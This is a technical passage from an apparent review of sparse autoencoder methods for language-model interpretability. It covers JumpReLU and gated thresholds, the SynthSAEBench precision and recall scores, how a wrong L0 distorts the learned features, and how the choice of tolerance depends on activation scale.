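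Suppose θ_i rises by a small amount δ. Latent i then switches off on every token whose pre-activation lies between θ_i and θ_i + δ. If p_i is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation, this is a share p_i(θ_i)δ of all tokens. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, but the reconstruction loses the vector θ_i d_i. If e is the part of the state vector that the other latents leave unexplained, the squared error rises by

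$$I_i = \|e\|^2 - \|e - \theta_i d_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot e - \theta_i^2 \|d_i\|^2.$$

The slope of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(\theta_i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big).$$

If activations at the threshold reduce the error by more than λ on average, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. It settles where activations of exactly θ_i reduce the error by λ on average.

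When d_i has length one and the encoder is accurate, d_i · e equals θ_i at the threshold. I_i is then θ_i², and the threshold settles at √λ, as in the one-latent calculation of hard thresholding. If many pre-activations near the threshold are spurious, the state vector contains less of d_i than the encoder estimates. If it contains only 60% as much on average, I_i is 0.2θ_i² and the threshold settles at √(5λ), about 2.2√λ. A latent with a less accurate encoder therefore gets a higher threshold, which a single cut-off for the whole dictionary could not provide.

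In practice, a batch of tokens contains none whose pre-activation is exactly θ_i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. For a batch of N tokens and a window of width w, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{1}{N w} \sum_{\text{tokens in window}} (I_i - \lambda).$$

Suppose the batch has 4,096 tokens, w is 0.001 and λ is 0.0008. If four tokens fall in the window, with I_i values of 0.0010, 0.0008, 0.0006 and 0.0004, the sum of I_i − λ is −0.0004 and the estimated slope is about −0.0001, so the threshold rises slightly.

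If the window is too narrow, it contains few tokens and the estimate is noisy, but widening it too far biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers if they first scaled the state vectors to a mean squared length of one. Giving tokens near the centre of the window more weight made little difference.

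The software implementation replaces the slope of each step function, which is zero almost everywhere, with an artificial slope inside the window. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that their choice of artificial slopes gives exactly the estimate above, so the technique is justified here by more than its practical success.

Training can be slow. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post that favours a different method, reports that L0 barely falls until more than a billion tokens into training, and that the original method never worked for its author on a toy model. Small training steps may be part of the reason. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001 and train its logarithm with a learning rate of 0.00007. Their optimiser moves the logarithm by at most about that much per step, so raising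 a threshold from 0.001 to 0.03 would take about 49,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, even if every step pushed the same way. They trained each dictionary on 8 billion tokens.

The same technique can train a dictionary towards a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², which grows as the count moves away from the target in either direction. Dictionaries trained this way on the residual stream after layer 20 came close to their targets and had about the same fidelity as ordinary JumpReLU dictionaries.

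### Gated dictionaries

Gated dictionaries, which the same team introduced a few months earlier, also give each latent a threshold. Their encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate value g_i and a magnitude m_i:

$$f_i = \mathbf{1}\{g_i > 0\} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i).$$

The gate decides whether the latent is active and the magnitude decides how strongly. The training loss in the Gated paper has three terms:

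$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\|_2^2.$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, which applies only to the gate values. The first term gives the gate no training signal because the gate values pass through a step function, and the penalty alone would push every gate shut. The third term prevents this by training the gate values to reconstruct the state vector on their own, using a copy of the decoder that this term cannot change. Letting the third term train the decoder too made the sparsity–fidelity curve worse.

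With separate weights for the gate and the magnitude, the encoder would have twice as many parameters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead give both the same direction in the state space and let only their scales and biases differ. If u is the component of the state vector along the shared direction, then

$$g = u + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad m = \rho u + b_{\text{mag}},$$

where ρ is a positive scale. The gate opens when u exceeds −b_gate, which is the same as m exceeding

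$$\theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}.$$

For example, with ρ = 2, b_gate = −3 and b_mag = −1, the threshold is 5. When u is 2.9, the magnitude is 4.8 and the gate is closed, so the activation is 0, but when u is 3.1, the activation is 5.2.

A gated latent with shared weights is therefore a JumpReLU latent if this θ is positive. If θ is negative, the gate is open whenever m is positive, and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU. If the weights are not shared, the gate and the magnitude depend on different directions, so the gate can be open when the activation is arbitrarily small. Separate weights also performed slightly worse in the Gated paper's tests on a one-layer model.

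### Tolerance and share counts under thresholds

As with BatchTopK, if the tolerance is below the smallest threshold in a JumpReLU dictionary, the count equals raw L0. The same is true of gated dictionaries with shared weights and positive thresholds.

The smallest of the 131,072 thresholds may be far below the typical one, though. A tolerance between the two would remove activations from some latents but not others, and the right tolerance also depends on the scale of the activations. A latent with a low threshold does not necessarily have many weak activations. If almost no pre-activations fall near θ_i, the slope is close to zero and the threshold stays where it started, but there are also few activations near it to remove.

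A share count can still be lower than raw L0. Suppose one latent has an activation of 0.8, ten others have activations of 0.03, and all eleven thresholds are just under 0.03. If the directions have length one, the squared contributions sum to 0.649, and the strong latent and three of the others supply 99% of that sum. Raw L0 is 11 and the share count is 4.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried their own soft count, based on effects on the language model's output. They multiplied each activation by the rate at which the score of the correct next token changes along the latent's direction, then converted the absolute values of these products into shares that sum to one. Applying the entropy count described earlier to these shares gives an effective number of active latents, which they divided by L0. If four active latents have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is about 2.6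 and the ratio is 0.64.

For all three architectures, dictionaries with a higher L0 spread their effects more evenly over their active latents, and the trend seemed strongest for TopK. Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries gave almost identical results, except on the residual stream after layer 31. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against using this result to judge the quality of latents. Still, it shows that two dictionaries with the same raw L0 can differ in how many latents matter to the output, even when neither has activations close to zero.

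### The 2024 evaluation

The team trained JumpReLU, TopK and gated sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had 131,072 latents, and the team trained each type at several sparsity levels. They excluded special tokens, such as the start-of-text token, when measuring L0, downstream loss and normalised reconstruction error.

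At a given L0, JumpReLU dictionaries consistently reconstructed the states better than gated ones, and they did at least as well as TopK dictionaries, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because JumpReLU takes less compute to train, with no sorting of activations and no auxiliary loss. All the published results come from one language model, though preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

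Weak activations probably explain little of JumpReLU's lead over gated dictionaries, since a gated latent with shared weights usually has a threshold too. The two encoders can compute the same function, so the difference should come from training. A comment under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the forum post that announced the work, supports this. When a reader asked whether the activation function or the L0 penalty mattered more, one of the researchers replied, from memory and without figures, that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse curves, "definitely not significantly better than Gated". The researchers could not run the opposite test in their set-up, with the L0 penalty and a plain ReLU, because without thresholds the penalty has nothing to train.

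Interpretability was similar across the three architectures. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 dictionaries without knowing which architecture each came from. In an automated test, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activations. The correlation between predicted and true activations differed a little on average between architectures, but varied much more among the latents within each one.

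### The missing ReLU baseline

The Gemma 2 comparison doesn't include a plain ReLU dictionary. The nearest baseline is in the Gated paper, which compared ReLU and gated dictionaries on Gemma-7B, an earlier model in the same family. The ReLU dictionaries had 196,608 latents and the gated ones had 131,072. The table pairs dictionaries from layer 20 that recovered about the same share of the loss. "Live" is the percentage of latents that still fire.

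| Site | ReLU L0 | Loss recovered | Live | Gated L0 | Loss recovered | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 88% | 12.3 | 97.14% | 97% |
| Attention output | 25.1 | 82.96% | 92% | 10.1 | 84.01% | 90% |
| MLP output | 56.8 | 87.23% | 97% | 24.4 | 87.81% | 100% |
| MLP output | 321.1 | 90.30% | 57% | 46.6 | 90.30% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the ReLU dictionary needed more than twice as many active latents. In the last row it needed almost seven times as many, but 43% of its latents had died, so a failure of training may explain part of that gap. At the same L0, the gated dictionaries also raised the downstream loss much less. On the residual stream, with an L0 of about 28, the loss rose by 0.49 with the ReLU dictionary and by 0.25 with a gated one.

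Weak activations could explain some of this difference. They would explain the whole gap in the first row only if about 56% of the ReLU dictionary's activations were dispensable. On Pythia-70M, deleting about half of a ReLU dictionary's activations noticeably raised the downstream loss, so weak activations alone seem unlikely to explain the gap, although the models and dictionaries differ. Shrinkage also contributes. The ReLU dictionary in that row had a relative reconstruction bias (γ) of 0.88, compared with 0.997 for the gated one.

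These results compare ReLU with JumpReLU only indirectly. Gated dictionaries beat ReLU on one model and JumpReLU beat gated dictionaries on another, so JumpReLU very likely beats ReLU at the same raw L0, as Karvonen and colleagues later found on Gemma 2 2B. The size of the gap on Gemma 2 9B is unknown, as is how much of it weak activations account for.

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

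A threshold stops a latent from firing weakly, but it does not limit how often the latent fires. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, using 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more of these latents than gated dictionaries, though JumpReLU had no more than TopK. When they lowered the cutoff to 1% of tokens, gated dictionaries had as many as JumpReLU dictionaries, and considerably more at a high L0.

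Fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78 out of 131,072, fired on more than 10% of tokens, even in the dictionaries with the highest L0. These few latents can still account for a large part of L0, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates. For example, 70 latents that each fired on 20% of tokens would add 14 to L0.

The very frequent latents tended to be less interpretable, although they became more interpretable as the dictionaries became sparser. The human ratings were unlikely to reveal this problem, because a random sample of 405 latents would contain, on average, fewer than one very frequent latent. In a later update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents can mislead because it does not penalise a dictionary for latents that fire often and make little sense.

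The L0 penalty helps explain why these latents remain, because a latent that removes slightly more than λ of error on each of half of all tokens still lowers the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect that a different loss could reduce the number of these latents, but suspect that it might move JumpReLU's curve back towards the gated one. If so, JumpReLU's lead over gated dictionaries depends partly on latents that are hard to interpret.

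Researchers disagree about whether the very frequent latents are a defect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates them or they reflect something in the language model. They took a dictionary trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions spanned by its very frequent latents from the state vectors. A new dictionary trained on what remained had far fewer very frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents did not have this effect.

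Some of the very frequent latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, distinguish nouns, verbs and other meaningful words from the rest, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The initial-letter latents made up about 20% of the very frequent ones at layer 25. A language model plausibly needs information about position on every token, so a latent that represents it should be active very often. Sun and colleagues therefore object to penalties designed to remove such latents. But they explained fewer than half of the very frequent latents and suspect that some are a noisy mixture of rarer features.

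Many very frequent latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an activation cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues had found similar pairs in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries and conjectured that one latent cancels the other's spurious activations. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that most of these latents never fire together with their opposite. Cancelling would require both to fire on the same token, so the idea that each pair represents the two signs of one quantity fits better, at least for the dictionaries in that study. The abstract also reports that retraining from a different random start gives different individual latents that span the same space. The space seems to be a property of the language model, while the way a dictionary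 divides it into latents is partly arbitrary.

### Noise and the learned count

TopK sets L0 directly, but with a learned threshold, L0 also depends on the distribution of pre-activations. If that distribution changes and the threshold does not adjust enough, L0 changes. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found a large effect of this kind when they added random noise to a dictionary's pre-activations during training and evaluation.

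They studied variational sparse autoencoders, which sample each latent's value from a normal distribution instead of computing it exactly. Their JumpReLU version had 2,048 latents and used the penalty with a target L0 of 256. They trained it on the residual stream of a one-layer language model with several levels of initial noise.

| Initial noise (standard deviation) | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
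| None | 269.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.050 | 270.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.607 | 121.7 | 0.34 |

Moderate noise left L0 close to the target, but the two highest noise levels reduced it to 203 and 122. Baker and Li attribute this drop to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds. This does not explain the L0 of 331 at a noise level of 0.223. Noise can also lift the pre-activations of absent features above the threshold, and that effect may have dominated at this level. Training lasted only 10,000 steps, so the thresholds may have had too little time to adjust.

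Reconstruction results are hard to compare when L0 varies, so Baker and Li compared only the noise levels at which L0 was between 240 and 320.

Selection by threshold was nevertheless more consistent than TopK. Baker and Li passed the same token through each dictionary twice, with different random noise, and compared the sets of active latents. At the lowest noise level, about 224 of the JumpReLU dictionary's 270 latents were active both times, compared with about 116 of 256 for TopK. TopK selects latents only by the ranking of their pre-activations, and noise can reorder those that are close together. A JumpReLU latent well above its threshold stays active whatever happens to the others.

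The experiment covered one layer of one small model, and about one latent in eight was active, far more than in the Gemma 2 dictionaries. Ordinary JumpReLU dictionaries also don't add noise to their pre-activations. Text that differs from the training data might cause the same problem more often, since the thresholds stay fixed while the pre-activations change. A JumpReLU dictionary's L0 therefore depends on the text used to measure it as well as on the dictionary.

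## Synthetic data where the active features are known

Baker and Li could measure how noise changed the set of active latents, but could not tell which latents should have been active. Nobody knows which features a language model represents on a given token, so researchers can't tell whether a weak activation is correct or spurious. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem for a few latents whose features are easy to check in the text, such as Arabic script. Synthetic data avoids it for every latent, because researchers choose the features and which ones are active on each sample.

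### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

In February 2026, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench*. Its standard data set has 16,384 features, each a direction of length one in a space of 768 dimensions. The software generates a state vector in four steps:

1. Draw the set of active features. The most common is active on about 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
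2. Draw a strength for each active feature from a normal distribution. The mean strength runs from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,884 of the features. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, as "poodle" requires "dog", and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add the results to a constant vector.

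On average, 34 features are active per sample. Unlike the Gaussian example, the data include overlap between feature directions. The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so a feature of strength 5 can add 0.75 to the pre-activation of an absent neighbour's latent.

### Precision and recall

The benchmark's dictionaries have 4,096 latents and train on 200 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a dictionary smaller than the number of features because they expect any dictionary for a real language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on a sample, so 25 is the natural target for L0.

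To score a latent, the benchmark matches it to the feature whose direction has the largest absolute cosine similarity with the latent's decoder direction. It treats the latent as a yes-or-no detector of that feature, counting any activation above zero as a yes. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The benchmark averages each score over all latents.

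Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 60%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 0.72.

A separate score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs latents with features one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average over the pairs. It does not take firing into account.

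### Results at the same L0

For the L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, a controller compares a running average of L0 with the target during training and adjusts the weight of the sparsity penalty. The table gives *SynthSAEBench*'s published scores at two L0 targets.

| Architecture | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Mean cosine with matched features at 25 | Explained variance at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
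| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The L1 dictionaries explain only 3 percentage points less variance than JumpReLU at an L0 of 25, but their F1 is 0.18 lower. This table does not separate precision from recall, but L0 links the two. If TP is the average number of correct activations per sample, then over the whole dictionary precision is TP divided by the dictionary's L0, and recall is TP divided by the number of matched features present. Therefore

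$$\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{matched features present per sample}}{L_0}.$$

When the L0 and the number of truly active features are both 25, precision equals recall, so a dictionary with a lower F1 must also have lower precision. If precision and recall equalled the F1 in the table, the L1 dictionary would have about 14 correct and 11 spurious activations per sample, and the JumpReLU dictionary about 18 and 7. These figures are rough because the published F1 weights rare and common latents equally, and because about 10% of the L1 latents match the same feature as another latent. Still, the L1 dictionaries' precision is very probably lower than the JumpReLU dictionaries' at the same L0.

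The formula also shows why recall increases relative to precision as L0 rises. Consistent with this, the benchmark's measurements show recall rising and precision falling at higher L0.

Low precision could come from strong spurious activations as well as weak ones. The L1 dictionaries also have the lowest mean cosine, and a latent that points between two features will fire, perhaps strongly, on both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a similar weakness in a much smaller model with 32 features in 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, TopK dictionaries recovered all 22 of the well-represented features in each of three runs, while L1 dictionaries recovered 77% on average. That paper's score is also called precision, but it counts the directions found rather than correct firings.

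A low F1 can have causes other than weak activations. Matching pursuit has the lowest F1 in the table, although, like gradient pursuit, it should have few activations close to zero. It also has the highest explained variance. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more variance, but its F1 fell. They conclude that it uses the overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

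### The missing test with a cut-off

None of these dictionary scores uses a cut-off above zero. The only detectors with a tuned cut-off are the benchmark's logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on state vectors labelled with the correct answers. For each feature, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F1 on held-out samples. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall. Training on the correct answers explains much of their lead over the dictionaries, but the cut-off may explain some of it, especially for L1 dictionaries.

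In the earlier Gaussian example, with a bias of −3σ, noise activates a latent on 0.135% of samples. If the latent's feature is present on 0.1% of samples and always activates it, the latent's precision is 43%. Deleting activations below σ reduces false activations to about 0.003% of samples and raises precision to 97%, with no loss of recall. A latent for a feature present on 40% of samples has a precision of 99.8% even without the cut-off. Average precision across latents is therefore sensitive to weak noise if many latents represent rare features.

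Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have published their trained dictionaries, so a test of this on the benchmark would need no new training:

1. Run the L1 dictionaries with an L0 of about 45, the highest in the benchmark, on fresh samples.
2. Group each latent's activations by size and record how often its matched feature is present in each group.
3. Delete activations below a range of cut-offs, and recompute L0, precision and recall each time.
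4. At the cut-off that brings L0 down to 25, compare F1 with the JumpReLU dictionary's 0.732.

If F1 rose from around 0.56 to around 0.73, weak activations would account for most of the gap. If F1 barely changed, the cause would be the directions or spurious activations too strong for a cut-off to remove.

Two later results on the benchmark come close to this test. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a forum post, describes how Anthropic's Claude, left to work overnight, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, and later, with occasional human input, to 0.97. Bussmann, one of the creators of BatchTopK, then reported 0.989 with a method that asks of each active latent whether removing it would hurt the reconstruction. If r is the part of the state vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, the latent's score is

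$$s_i = r \cdot d_i + f_i\,\|d_i\|^2,$$

which measures how much of direction d_i the other latents leave unexplained. The method sets the activation to zero if the score is below a threshold, and it removed roughly a third of the active latents.

This threshold applies to the score, not the activation, so it can delete a strong activation and keep a weak one. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the directions have length one. If a latent has an activation of 3 and the reconstruction overshoots by 2.8 along its direction, the score is 0.2 and the method deletes the activation. A latent with an activation of 1.2 and no error along its direction scores 1.2, so its activation stays. The gain in F1 shows that many activations were spurious, but not that they were small.

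A plain cut-off would also work more easily on the standard data than on a language model. The strengths of most features vary by less than 1 around a mean of 4 to 5, so a true feature is seldom weak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested wider spreads, with standard deviations of up to 10. F1 fell for every architecture at the widest spreads, because a weak true feature is hard to tell from interference. The L1 dictionaries then had the best mean cosine, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. The test above should therefore include this harder data.

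### Why a wrong L0 gives wrong features

The benchmark's dictionaries have a natural target for L0 because the number of active features is known. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when a dictionary misses that target. Their toy model, described earlier, has 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 are active on average. BatchTopK dictionaries trained at an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and at 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

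The mixing at a low L0 follows from the reconstruction error. Suppose latents i and j point exactly along features i and j, and on some samples both features are present but only latent i is active. If latent i tilts towards feature j by a small amount ε, it recovers a little of the missing feature, and the squared error on those samples falls by about 2ε m_i m_j, where m_i and m_j are the features' strengths. On all other samples, the tilt raises the error only by an amount proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the reduction is larger than the increase, so gradient descent moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for TopK dictionaries that use the same weights in the encoder and decoder.

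They also give a numerical example with two features of strength 1 and only one active latent allowed. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. Neither occurs on the remaining 20%. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that mixes features 1 and 2 in the ratio 6 to 4 has an average squared error of 0.154.

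A high L0 harms the latents for a different reason. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post, describes a toy model with 20 features, of which about five are active. The latents were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6, and most were completely wrong at 8. According to the post, an autoencoder with spare activations can reconstruct the data perfectly in several ways, and training does not favor the true one.

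Training also recovered more easily from an L0 that was too high than from one that was too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the 50-feature model at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the dictionary learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The correct L0 is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked in the decoder for a sign that latents were mixing features. Latents that contain a component of the same feature have more similar decoder directions, so they averaged the absolute cosine between every pair of directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200, across more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma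 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the published dictionaries they surveyed, across various models, have an L0 below 100.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the toy results. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine stays almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so it can rule out a very low L0 but not identify an exact value, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. On layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

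A dictionary with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the dictionaries 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Random directions overlap far more in 100 dimensions than in 768, which may be why the other architectures recovered so few features.

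### Matching a count that includes spurious activations

The correct L0 is the number of features present, while raw L0 is the number of active latents. The two are equal only if there are as many spurious activations as features that the dictionary misses.

In the Gaussian example with 40 features present, the dictionary with a bias of −3σ finds all 40 and has a raw L0 of about 62. A researcher who knew that the correct L0 was 40 would conclude that the dictionary was too dense and raise the L1 penalty. If that moved the bias to −4σ, raw L0 would fall to about 40.5, but the true activations would shrink further and the dictionary would lose the weakest true features.

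An L1 dictionary whose raw L0 matches the target can have the opposite problem. By the rough estimate above, the benchmark's L1 dictionary with an L0 of 25 detects only about 14 of the 25 features present. It may therefore behave like a dictionary whose L0 is too low, which is the more harmful error. The features it misses leave part of the state vector unexplained, and tilting other latents towards them would reduce the reconstruction error. The L1 dictionaries' low mean cosine is consistent with this but does not establish it, because *Sparse but Wrong* tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

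The estimate of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B has the same restriction, because it comes mainly from BatchTopK dictionaries, whose cut-off excludes the weakest activations. An L1 dictionary with a raw L0 of 200 on the same layer could have far fewer than 200 activations above a comparable cut-off, so 200 is not a safe target for an L1 dictionary's raw L0.

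## Choosing the tolerance: units, scale and reporting

Counting only activations above a tolerance ε could make the L0 of an L1 dictionary comparable with that of a BatchTopK dictionary, but the right ε depends on the scale of the activations. An evaluation from May 2026 used a tolerance count without reporting ε.

### The elastic net evaluation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cited earlier for its measure of shrinkage, proposes a dictionary called the adaptive elastic net. It has an ordinary ReLU encoder and the training loss

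$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i f_i^2.$$

Each latent has its own weight w_i, which depends on its average activation during recent training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weight is the square root of the ratio of a reference value to the latent's own average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. The reference value is the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents. A latent averaging a quarter of the reference value has a weight of 2, and one averaging four times the reference value has a weight of 0.5. Very active latents should therefore shrink less than under plain L1. This contradicts the paper's discussion of its results, which says that highly active latents are penalized more heavily.

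For a single latent with a direction of length one, the best activation is

$$f^* = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{z - \lambda_1 w}{1 + 2\lambda_2}\right).$$

With the λ₂ of 0.0001 used on Llama, the divisor is 1.0002, so the function is almost exactly soft thresholding. Activations can still be arbitrarily close to zero, so L0 depends on how researchers count them.

The paper counts latents with |h_i| > ε, where h_i is the activation and ε is "a small numerical constant". It gives no value for ε in this count, but it uses 0.00001 in the formula for w_i, where ε prevents division by zero. If the count uses the same value, the result is practically raw L0. In the earlier Gaussian example, with a bias of −3σ and σ = 1, this tolerance would exclude about one spurious activation per 1,400 tokens.

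A latent counts as dead if its largest activation over 10,000 training steps is at most ε, so a larger ε could raise the number of dead latents as well as lower L0.

The table compares the elastic net with TopK. The Pythia-70M dictionaries have 4,096 latents, and the results are means over three training runs. The Llama dictionaries have 131,072 latents.

| Model and target L0 | L0, TopK | L0, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net |
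|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 16 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia, 32 | 32.0 | 33.9 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia, 128 | 128.0 | 127.5 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama, 32 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama, 64 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama, 128 | 127.8 | 125.8 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

TopK explained more variance in every row. The elastic net usually kept more latents alive, but the researchers trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to prevent dead latents. The comparison therefore probably overstates how many latents die with TopK.

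The paper does not explain why TopK with k = 128 has an L0 of 127.8 on Llama. The most likely reason is that some tokens had fewer than 128 positive pre-activations and a ReLU set the rest of the selected values to zero, as OpenAI's code does. Raw L0 would then also be 127.8. The tolerance could have caused the difference only if some of the 128 largest activations on a token were positive but below ε, which is very unlikely if ε is 0.00001.

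The shortfall of 0.2 could come from one missing latent on every fifth token, or from many missing latents on a few tokens. For example, the researchers split text into sequences of 128 tokens, so the average would be 127.8 if the first token of each sequence had about 26 fewer active latents than the others. A raw count alongside the tolerance count would show whether ε contributed to the shortfall.

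### Input scale and decoder length

Suppose a researcher multiplies every state vector by a number s. The same dictionary still works if its activations, biases and thresholds are also multiplied by s. Training leads to an equivalent dictionary if the weight of an L1 penalty is multiplied by s, or that of an L0 penalty by s², because the squared error grows by a factor of s². Explained variance and raw L0 stay the same, but the tolerance count changes unless ε is also multiplied by s.

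This matters because research groups scale their inputs differently. The elastic net researchers scale each state vector to a length of √d, where d is its number of dimensions, while Gao and colleagues scale theirs to a length of one. The table shows the ε that equals 1% of the state vector's length under each scaling, for decoder directions of length one.

| Set-up | Length of the state vector | ε at 1% of that length |
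|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Elastic net, Pythia-70M (d = 512) | 22.6 | 0.23 |
| Elastic net, Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096) | 64 | 0.64 |

An ε of 0.01 in OpenAI's set-up therefore corresponds to 0.64 in the Llama set-up. Even within the elastic net paper, the same ε would be 2.8 times smaller on Llama than on Pythia, relative to the length of the state vectors.

Without scaling, the meaning of ε can change from layer to layer. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, reports that when its author trained dictionaries on several layers at once, the scale of the latents' activations and the lengths of the state vectors both differed.

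Researchers can scale each token's state vector separately or multiply all the vectors by one constant. A single constant preserves the vectors' relative lengths, so an ε of 0.5 is 1% of a state vector of length 50 but 0.25% of one of length 200. Scaling each token separately, as in the elastic net paper, removes this difference.

The tolerance count also depends on the length of the decoder directions, as the L1 penalty does. Suppose a latent has an activation of 0.012 and a decoder direction of length one, and ε is 0.01. Halving its encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder direction changes neither the output nor raw L0, but the activation falls to 0.006, so the tolerance count leaves the latent out.

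This exchange works for any latent in a ReLU dictionary, and in a JumpReLU dictionary if the threshold is halved too. In a TopK dictionary, halving one latent's pre-activation could push it out of the top k and change the output, so the exchange works only if it is applied after selection or if every latent changes by the same factor.

Researchers who hold every decoder direction at length one, as in the elastic net paper, avoid the problem. Others can count contributions, f_i‖d_i‖, which this exchange leaves unchanged. Dividing by the length of the state vector removes the dependence on input scale as well:

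$$\text{relative tolerance count} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{f_i\|d_i\| > \tau\,\|x - b_{\text{dec}}\|\}\Big].$$

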